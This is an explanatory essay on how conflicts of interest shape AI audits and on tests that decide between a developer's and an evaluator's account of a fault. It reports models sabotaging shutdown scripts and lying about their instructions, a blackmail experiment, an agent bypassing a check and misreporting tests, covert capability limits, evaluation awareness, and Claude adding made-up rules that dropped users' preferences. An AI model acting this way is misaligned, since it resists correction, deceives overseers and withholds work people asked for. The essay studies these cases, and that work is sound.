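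Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and interpreted it differently. The more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors. Bonsall attributes this to a better flow of private information when an agency has a contract with the issuer. The two interpretations are compatible, since a closer relationship could give an agency both better information and a reason to be generous. An AI evaluator faces the same trade-off, because cutting every tie with developers would remove some of its reasons for leniency but also much of its information.

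Auditors' familiarity with a supplier may affect what they report, as may who pays them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when the team had visited that supplier before. They also reported fewer when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male. These correlations may have other explanations. A supplier may have fixed its problems by the second visit, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest. The pattern is still consistent with the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment rules out that kind of explanation.

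### What sponsorship changes in a study

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how a study's findings vary with who pays for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The estimate for results on harm was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

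Sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual tests of method, such as how researchers allocated patients to treatments. They did better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that standard quality checks don't detect. It could come from choices made before the trial begins, such as which rival treatment to compare the drug with. A more innocent possible explanation is that companies pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed.

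Sponsorship seems to affect the wording of conclusions in particular. Conclusions agreed with the results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Although the industry-sponsored studies estimated smaller benefits, 18 of 19 reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. This difference in conclusions was just short of statistical significance. If AI audits are similar, a sponsor's influence is most likely to appear in the conclusions auditors draw from their observations, so it would help readers to study the counts of what the system did before the executive summary.

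*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres and reports no significant link between funding source and conclusions. But the conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 non-industry ones (64%). That ratio, about 1.26, is close to what Lundh and colleagues found, though 11 non-industry trials are too few to confirm or rule out a difference of that size. More recent evidence suggests that funding matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding that included industry.

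These effects are modest compared with those in Gujarat. A ratio of 1.3 justifies giving a sponsored study somewhat less weight, but not ignoring it. Much of the difference between the two fields is probably because regulators, journals and competitors check drug trials, whereas hardly anybody was repeating the Gujarat auditors' measurements.

### Bias without intent

None of this shows whether the people involved knew what they were doing. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers, judged five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts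 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors' pay didn't depend on their answers, and they didn't have to justify them to a client.

The real effect could also be larger, because the auditors had reasons to guard against bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, the difference on a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, was not statistically significant.

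The second experiment put members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an agent. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to neutral experts' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Leaning towards their clients now lost them money, so they presumably believed their valuations. They knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

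Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on their private valuations, and neither did getting to know the client personally in the third experiment. Each experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, so it could detect only a large effect, and the bond ratings suggest that larger sums do matter. But agents on a flat fee were biased even though they had nothing to gain from it. Turning down a developer's money therefore removes one cause of bias, but not the habit of seeing the question from the side an auditor works with.

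The third experiment also bears on how much to trust an auditor's confidence. When asked to bet on whether their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% of the agents bet that they were, but only 25% were that close.

### Telling readers about the conflict

Auditors usually disclose a conflict of interest and let readers make allowances for it, but readers do so crudely. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of hypothetical drug trials, varying each trial's rigour and funding source. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as heavily as weak ones.

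A reader of AI audits could easily make a similar mistake by discounting a paid evaluator's negative findings as much as its clean ones.

Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this interest than when they didn't. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse. Advisers may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once they have warned people, or they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. An evaluator with a reputation to protect has more to lose than an anonymous adviser in a laboratory, but disclosing an evaluator's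 funding still doesn't replace an independent check.

### Free access in place of fees

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funding includes gifts from foundations and individuals, some money from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it could not remove.

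However, the free model use that METR accepts can be worth a great deal. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research used about $400,000 of free credits over six days at OpenAI while investigating how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They disclosed this in their report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

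That sum makes the conflict look worse than it probably was. The credits paid for an OpenAI model to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which three people could not have read in the time. They are more like a Gujarat auditor's laboratory costs than its profit. Access that continues between evaluations is more serious. Barnes wrote that several labs give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. An evaluator whose other research depends on that access risks losing it each time it publishes.

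In an account of its early 2026 risk assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It let companies withdraw silently partway through, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting the removal of information. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations.

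That reply has some merit. METR did publish the uncomfortable conclusion that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Its rule for omissions also excludes weak claims rather than strong ones, and the admission brought METR no obvious benefit.

However, METR applied the rule in private to its own draft. The accountants in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment leaned towards their client on open questions like whether a claim is "solidly defensible", and the agents in the later experiments couldn't tell how far they had leaned. METR's statement is good evidence that its staff believe their conclusions, but weaker evidence that staff with no relationship to protect would have left out the same claims. Showing a list of the omitted claims to a reviewer who has no dealings with the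 companies would do more to settle this than a further assurance.

### Interests in finding faults

An auditor can also have reasons to be too harsh. The clearest parallel is a rating agency that charges investors, because an investor who has bet against a company gains from a low rating. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned one such agency, Egan-Jones, for false statements in an application. The agency had said it didn't know whether its subscribers were betting for or against particular securities, but in some cases its staff did know.

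*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students acted as analysts rating a company. All the students received output from the same credit model. They gave higher ratings if an important client stood to gain from the company's success, and lower ones if the client stood to gain from its failure. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and so more likely to notice an inaccurate rating. Students are not professional analysts, but the result suggests that changing who pays can reverse a bias without removing it.

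Nonprofit evaluators and campaign groups depend on donors rather than investors. People who give money because they fear AI may give more after an alarming report, and such reports also attract journalists' attention. This incentive exists even if nobody asks for a particular finding. METR's mission statement, which warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems, shows a possible motive for raising alarm. But METR's fundraising page, *Why donate?*, lists among its achievements a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That is some evidence against the motive, because an organisation that cared only about raising alarm would have had little reason to advertise the result.

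Conviction can bias an evaluator who has no money at stake, just as the flat-fee agents took their clients' side. An ambiguous transcript may look like scheming to someone who joined an evaluator to prevent a catastrophe, and like a misunderstanding to someone who joined a developer to build useful products. Both can be sincere, so asking about their motives helps little. It helps more to have them commit to a way of counting before they see the transcripts, or to have people score the transcripts without knowing which model produced them.

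Competitors have the most obvious interest in finding each other's faults, and they have the staff and computing power to do it. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept wrong answers rare but made the models less useful.

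Praising a competitor goes against a company's own interests, so Anthropic's favourable words about o3 deserve more weight than the same words from OpenAI. Its criticism of the other two models needs more checking. The absence of harsher criticism does too, because each company knew that the other was about to publish and both may have wished to continue the exchange. Skill is also a problem, because each company used tests it had developed in-house and knew its own models far better. Anthropic warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

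### Remedies

The Gujarat package is the only remedy that has been tested in a randomised trial. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it costs about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefits are worth $7,300. They also argue that its parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checks the readings, auditors can collect the higher fee and still invent figures. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. A regulator or developer that adopts only one part shouldn't expect the 80% improvement.

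For frontier AI, random assignment and payment from a common pool are still proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outside organisations that now work inside them. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party likewise hired the auditor directly. The Gujarat experiment would also be hard to copy exactly. The researchers there could draw on several dozen audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such start-up costs are high. But longer assignments also make auditors more familiar with the developer, and in factories such familiarity was associated with fewer reported violations.

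Limits on how long an auditor may serve have a weaker record. The factory study gives some reason to send new teams, but Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors were missing most of the breaches. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors around the time of the 2002 accounting reforms, but Congress didn't adopt it. The factory study also points to training and experience, which are easier to improve and don't require anyone to give up control of hiring.

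Re-checks may work better for AI than for factory emissions, because emissions change from day to day, while a developer can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested. A second team could then rerun a random fifth of the tests, without the first team knowing which ones. The developer would have to keep the model available and give both teams the same access. The teams would also need to agree in advance on how to word and score the tests, because AI testing has no standard procedure like the one for sampling a chimney.

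A bonus for accuracy is harder to arrange, because somebody has to know the right answer. Economists have suggested that the person who pays the inspector could secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. AI researchers already have models with planted faults, like the 56 in the AuditBench experiment, which they could mix with ordinary models and give to evaluators. An evaluator that fails to report a fault may still lack skill rather than candour. To distinguish the two, the organiser could compare how often an evaluator reports planted faults when it believes its client will see the result and when it believes nobody will.

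METR refuses payment and does not accept donations from developers' employees, but nobody has tested how much these policies change what it reports. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such standards would help with the problem METR describes in its own work, because an evaluator's requests would no longer use up the company's goodwill.

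## How can one test whether the developer's explanation is right?

The evaluator believes that the coding agent misreports its testing, and the developer believes that an ambiguous instruction misled it. One can test the agent again with a clearer instruction, since what each side stands to gain doesn't show which is right. The false reports should continue if the evaluator is right and nearly disappear if the developer is. This is a discriminating test, meaning an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

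### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Both sides should first write down their explanations in enough detail to make numerical predictions. "The instruction was ambiguous" fits almost any result. The developer might instead predict that false reports will fall to 0.5% of trials if the instruction reads "run the tests, then report which ones you ran", while the evaluator predicts that the rate will stay at 6%.

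Then they need a case where the predictions differ. Repeating the original 200 trials wouldn't help, because both sides expect about 12 false reports again. Once they have chosen the new instruction, they should agree on the number of trials, how they will interpret each possible result, and whether running two tests out of five and reporting "the tests" counts as a false report. They should test the version in dispute, since a later one may behave better for unrelated reasons, and publish the result whatever it is.

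Summerfield and colleagues suggest two established practices for research on scheming. One is pre-registration, which means publishing the plan of an experiment before running it. The other is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design the experiment together.

Suppose that with the clear instruction the agent makes 2 false reports in 200 trials. Each false report is 12 times less probable under the developer's account (0.5%) than under the auditor's (6%), but each of the 198 honest reports is slightly more probable. Multiplying these together gives

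(0.005 / 0.06)² × (0.995 / 0.94)¹⁹⁸ ≈ 540

The result therefore favours the developer's explanation by about 540 to 1. By the odds rule, a reader who put the chance of a fault at 69% after the independent auditor's report should now put it at about 0.4%.

| False reports in 200 trials | Account favoured | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer's | about 87,000 to 1 |
| 2 | Developer's | about 540 to 1 |
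| 4 | Developer's | about 3 to 1 |
| 5 | Auditor's | about 4 to 1 |
| 10 | Auditor's | about 1.3 million to 1 |

Ten false reports would be a rate of 5%, close to the original 6%, so the clearer wording would have made little difference and the developer's explanation would have failed the test.

Four or five false reports would not fit either side's account well. A true rate of 2% makes four false reports about 13 times as probable as a rate of 0.5% does, so this result would suggest that the wording caused some of the original false reports and the agent's own tendencies caused the rest. The parties should allow for that possibility in advance, or each will claim that the result supports its own account.

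Odds of a million to one can't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that the 200 trials are independent. If they all use the same faulty program, any quirk of that program could affect every trial. Ten trials on each of 20 programs would be better evidence than 200 trials on one program.

### Matching the test to the explanation

If the developer says that the evaluator tested another version, the evaluator should run the same trials on both versions, with the same surrounding software. Testing only the final version can mislead, because an improvement might come from a change in that software. Apollo's finding about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 needed this comparison. The same test can check a claim that the developer has fixed the fault, as long as the evaluator adds new variations of the task, since the developer may have fixed only the published cases.

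If the developer blames the wording of an instruction, one can test that explanation by changing the wording, but it's hard to change only one thing. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* warns that an edit may remove only part of the suspected cause, or change something else by accident. For example, "Report which ones you ran" makes the coding agent's task clearer, but it may also suggest that somebody will check. If the false reports then disappear, the developer could be right about the wording, or the agent could just be more cautious because it expects a check. Testing a second wording that defines the report without hinting at a check would help to distinguish these explanations.

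If the developer says that the model was playing a role, the evaluator can make the scenario more realistic or remove the parts that encourage drama. The same post describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18% when the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The developer could fairly say that this instruction caused most of the blackmail, but would still have to explain the remaining 18%.

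Reading the transcripts is often the best way to find explanations worth testing. The paper *Model Incrimination* recommends reading a model's written reasoning for hypotheses and then changing the environment to test them. The reasoning isn't proof, because it may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

In one of the paper's cases, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. Existing errors in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

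The model took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort. If it had misunderstood the task, it would sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the situation as somebody else's, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model tended to avoid effort.

They also asked whether the model knew that the user would disapprove of the shortcut. If it did, they expected it to hide the shortcut by choosing a review too narrow to find it. The model didn't do this, but they treated the result as weak evidence because the model might have suspected a test or not understood the choice. They advise giving little weight to a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have detected the behaviour, for example because the test worked on a model known to behave that way.

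Sometimes the developer attributes the finding to chance. If an audit produces 12 false reports in 200 trials, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3.5% to 10%. Even no false reports in 100 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, while none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Hidden safeguards

A safeguard that the evaluator doesn't know about can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's testing and safety. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers called it "secret sabotage", and the company apologised and made the safeguard visible a day after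 the release (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

A share of 0.03% hardly matters to most customers, but an evaluator measuring how well a model can do AI research may send almost only such requests. Low scores would then reflect both the safeguard and the model's ability, and an outsider would struggle to separate the two. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Anthropic had modified prompts, altered activity inside the network and applied small amounts of extra training. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't observe these changes.

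After the reversal, Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened to a commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* who was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter wrote that Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that they knew about the switch only from the notice.

To test whether a safeguard caused the scores, the evaluator needs the developer to list every active intervention and show which requests triggered one. The evaluator then needs to repeat those requests with the interventions turned off. If the scores don't change, the safeguard wasn't the cause. Running more trials with the safeguard on can't settle the question, because it would affect all of them.

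### The dispute over shutdown

In July 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), an experiment that several groups then tried to explain. The researchers gave AI models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down, which would stop them from finishing. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when the instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction.

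Commenters objected that the models had conflicting instructions, because they couldn't both finish the task and allow the shutdown. Palisade tested this by trying four clearer wordings, including one that gave shutdown "priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's models often still disabled the shutdown script. OpenAI's codex-mini did so in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. OpenAI trains its models to put the system prompt above a user's requests, but they sabotaged the script more often when Palisade moved the instruction there.

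OpenAI doesn't show users its models' reasoning, so Palisade asked the models to explain their behaviour. Many answered that they had needed to finish the task, but some claimed they had been told to override the shutdown, when they had been told the opposite. Palisade also tested for a survival drive by warning the models that they would "never run again". Resistance rose in every model it tested, though Palisade thought it likely that the models recognised the situation as fictional.

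Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning they could read, and ran it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately gave the command that would trigger the shutdown. The model complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and in 84% when warned that it must allow a shutdown.

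In the other 16%, the model's reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro itself classify the reasoning, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

The researchers then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else and that it should keep giving the command. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 where they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, given the same instructions, each complied in all 500 runs. As a control, the researchers kept the original instructions but sent the shutdown notice only after the model had submitted its answers. With nothing left to finish, all three models complied every time.

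This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused most of the resistance. The researchers had developed the wording on Gemini and might have fitted it to that model's quirks, so testing it on OpenAI's models was a sensible check. They also work for the company that makes Gemini, but had no obvious reason to defend OpenAI.

However, the clearer instructions changed two things at once, by ranking the orders and by explaining how to comply. Gemini had sometimes given no command because it thought that was the right way to accept a shutdown, so some of the original "non-compliance" was a misunderstanding. Palisade counted only successful sabotage and wouldn't have included these cases, so the 7% compliance rate can't be compared directly with o3's 79 acts of sabotage.

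In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week project replicated the test on a small scale with Palisade's code, running o4-mini 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording (Palisade had found 23.4%) and in none with Google DeepMind's. A true rate of up to 3% could still produce no cases in 100 runs, but the drop from 15% is too large to attribute to chance.

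A commenter on Palisade's post tested a related explanation, that training had given the models a strong habit of completing tasks for a reward. The commenter rewrote the task so that the model would earn points for allowing the shutdown. Sabotage fell to none in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and one in 100 for codex-mini. Adding a warning like "you will never run again" made hardly any difference. The result for o3 is more convincing than the other two because the commenter had adjusted the wording using o4-mini and codex-mini.

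Palisade agreed that the models had mainly been trying to finish their task, and said it had never blamed a general survival drive. But it pointed out that clear wording did not eliminate resistance in every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results of Palisade's later study of thirteen models. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. A user instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the instruction applied even to unfinished tasks, and 2% when it gave shutdown priority over everything else.

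The two sides' results are therefore mostly compatible. When Google DeepMind's researchers ran Palisade's clarified wordings in their own environment, those wordings also worked less well than the researchers' own. The two sides still disagree, partly about what a successful wording shows. Palisade replied that there are so many possible prompts that somebody can always find one that removes a given behaviour. It added that readers should also ask how hard a researcher searched for a prompt that produced the behaviour, and said that it had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

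"Ambiguity" also seems too kind a word for some of Palisade's instructions. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post compared them to telling someone to take a maths quiz but to give up their pen if anyone came for it. A person told that wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison, because a sudden announcement there would seem to be part of the game. This comparison explains the behaviour but doesn't make it harmless, and the researchers say the results point to a real risk of accidents.

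Thorstad argues that the findings give little support to fears of catastrophe. The experiments used one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. Another commenter thought the explanation missed the point, because a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is doing exactly what theorists have long feared. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a goal the user sets and can override with a sentence is much less dangerous than one the model keeps from task to task.

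These experiments can't settle that disagreement, because both views predict the same results. A commenter suggested a test that might settle it. Researchers would train a goal into the model instead of putting it in the instructions, then see whether a clear order to allow the shutdown still worked.

### A wider critique, and replies to it

In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues criticised studies including the shutdown experiments for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and controls, using vague theories and exaggerating their interpretations. They proposed a control that would have suited the shutdown dispute, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over shutdown, the wavering is not evidence that it wants to survive.

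Their other examples show how an auditor's definitions can produce a negative finding. In a study of models cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which clearly supports the claim that it cheated. But the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves may just be bad ones. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the models to give wrong answers, so the results can't rule out that the models were just following instructions.

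Summerfield and colleagues also recount a story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model lied to a hired worker to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser, and the prompts aren't public. Given these details, the story is still evidence that GPT-4 could produce the lie, but much weaker evidence that it planned independently.

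A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers accepted much of this. He agreed that claims about how often a model misbehaves need controls, because anyone can make a model misbehave by telling it to. But he thought one demonstration could establish an ability if the behaviour was too sophisticated to be an accident. He also defended studies that look for exceptions to a rule. If a developer says its model always follows its guidelines, one clear exception refutes the claim, even without a control group. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of a UK AISI team, similarly distinguishes testing theories about misalignment from looking for failures.

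By that reasoning, whatever the instruction said, the 12 false reports refute a claim that the coding agent never misreports its testing. The rerun is needed to establish whether it does so under clear instructions.

The two sides disagree more sharply about language. Summerfield and colleagues prefer to avoid words such as "pretending" unless an experiment supports them, because a model can play many characters, as an actor can. The researcher replied that users meet the character a model usually plays, so it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and aims. The choice of words matters to auditors because a developer can reject "the agent lied" without disputing the transcripts, but would find it harder to reject "the agent reported tests that it hadn't run".

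Summerfield and colleagues disagree with people who think researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be so bad. They are right that the seriousness of a risk shouldn't change how anyone reads the evidence, but it can still justify acting on a low probability.

### When the model suspects a test

All these experiments rely on the assumption that the model behaves in the test much as it does in use, which is becoming harder to assume. In May 2026 Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognized that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Palisade's post cites an earlier experiment by Anthropic in which models showed more self-preservation when they stated in their reasoning that the situation was real.

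A clean finding is weaker evidence if the AI system may have suspected it was being tested, because that suspicion could also explain its good behaviour. Suppose the coding agent misreports 6% of its testing, but there is a 10% chance that it will recognise the rerun as a test and behave as well as a sound agent throughout. Two false reports in 200 trials would then favour the developer's explanation by only about 10 to 1, instead of 540 to 1. A reader who started out thinking there was a 69% chance of a fault would still put it at about 18%. Running thousands more trials would hardly help, because the 10% chance applies to the whole test.

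Test awareness usually weakens a negative finding less than a favourable one, since a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will show fewer faults than it has. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research on Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and then took that action on purpose. Gemini's reasoning about puzzles in the shutdown experiment is a milder example. Because the effect can go in either direction, its direction has to be measured for each model.

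An evaluator can vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same, for instance by using real customers' code instead of invented programs. It can also compare runs in which the reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. That comparison is weaker, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and the runs may differ in other ways. Records of ordinary use, if the developer keeps them, are better evidence. If the coding agent's false reports are as rare in customers' logs as in the rerun, suspicion of a test is an unlikely explanation.

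Summerfield and colleagues are wary of saying that models "know" they are being tested. Some of the evidence shows only that a model can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations when asked. An auditor needs to find out whether the signs of a test change the model's behaviour, and can do so without settling what the model knows.

### What an outside investigator would need

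On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for independent investigations after an AI agent acts against people's intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its questions. Some concern what happened:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
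- Did it try to deceive people, and did several copies of the model work together?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The others concern the cause:

- Did particular runs of reinforcement learning reward this behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned remedy deal with the cause?

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

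The coding agent's evaluator doesn't have most of this. It matters because a developer could pass the wording test and still have a model that learned to claim success whenever nobody checks. The classifiers might find thousands of cases where the model was rewarded for reporting tests that never ran, or almost none, and either result would be direct evidence about the cause.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first. Investigators also need to be able to reproduce the incident. If the agent used a live website that has since changed, or nobody saved the files it was working on, even full access to the model may not be enough.

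### When an explanation becomes an excuse

Suppose the agent makes 10 false reports in 200 trials with the clear instruction, and the developer replies that the new wording was ambiguous too. That could be true, since some instructions that looked clear in the shutdown experiments were much less effective than others. The explanation is worth testing again if the developer says what was still unclear, proposes a better wording and predicts the result.

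The developer's explanation becomes an excuse when the developer can no longer name a result that would count against it. If the explanation fits equally well whether there are 2, 10 or 50 false reports, none of those results supports it. A developer can nearly always safely say that some wording of the instructions would prevent the false reports, but that doesn't help customers who write their own.

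A developer that keeps trying wordings can also succeed by luck. If the true rate of false reports is 6% whatever the wording, a set of 20 trials has a 29% chance of showing none. A developer that tried ten wordings with 20 trials each would have a 97% chance of finding at least one with no false reports. It should report how many wordings it tried, and retest the successful one with new trials and new tasks.

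Auditors, like developers, can explain away unwelcome evidence, since they can dismiss any clean finding by saying that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. An auditor that makes this claim should say what it would expect to see if the suspicion were wrong, such as equally good behaviour in customers' logs, and accept that result if it comes.

### Claims that Claude sabotaged users' code

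In late November 2026 several programmers accused Claude of deliberately damaging their work. The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, an audit by Google's Gemini 4 Neon found that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski later said that he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code.

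That instruction makes Neon's verdict weak evidence, because it named the suspect and the offence, and a large body of code always contains something that a model could describe as sabotage. If Neon would report sabotage in 80% of such codebases regardless of who wrote them, the likelihood ratio of its report could be at most 1.25. Nobody has published the true rate. Kozloski could estimate it by giving Neon anonymized code from several models and human programmers and asking it, in neutral terms, to look for faults.

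Kozloski published better evidence for the observation, including the code that removed the preferences and a test showing its effect. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely, the opposite of what the company's engineers had asked for. Kozloski had not released logs to support the claim about the IQ model.

Keeper's own timeline gives mixed support for calling this sabotage. As Freedom Bunker recounts it, Claude left skin tone out of an update for the company's leaders and later drafted a message saying that every preference was in use. But Claude had also told an engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and had noted the change in the summary accompanying the code. Kozloski answered that no person had read every line, because the company produces about a million lines a week. Still, someone hiding sabotage would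 have had little reason to tell the engineer about the change.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed "overcaution", in which the model becomes too attached to rules it made up during a long task. If he is right, invented rules should appear in projects where Anthropic has nothing to gain, and Claude should remove them when a user asks it to review them, as Arbus suggested. If Claude were sabotaging Anthropic's competitors, the damage should be concentrated in AI research. The Keeper case fits overcaution better, and so does a complaint from a mobile game developer that Claude had treated a draft consultation paper as law. But a few cases that users chose to post can't show where the problem is most common.

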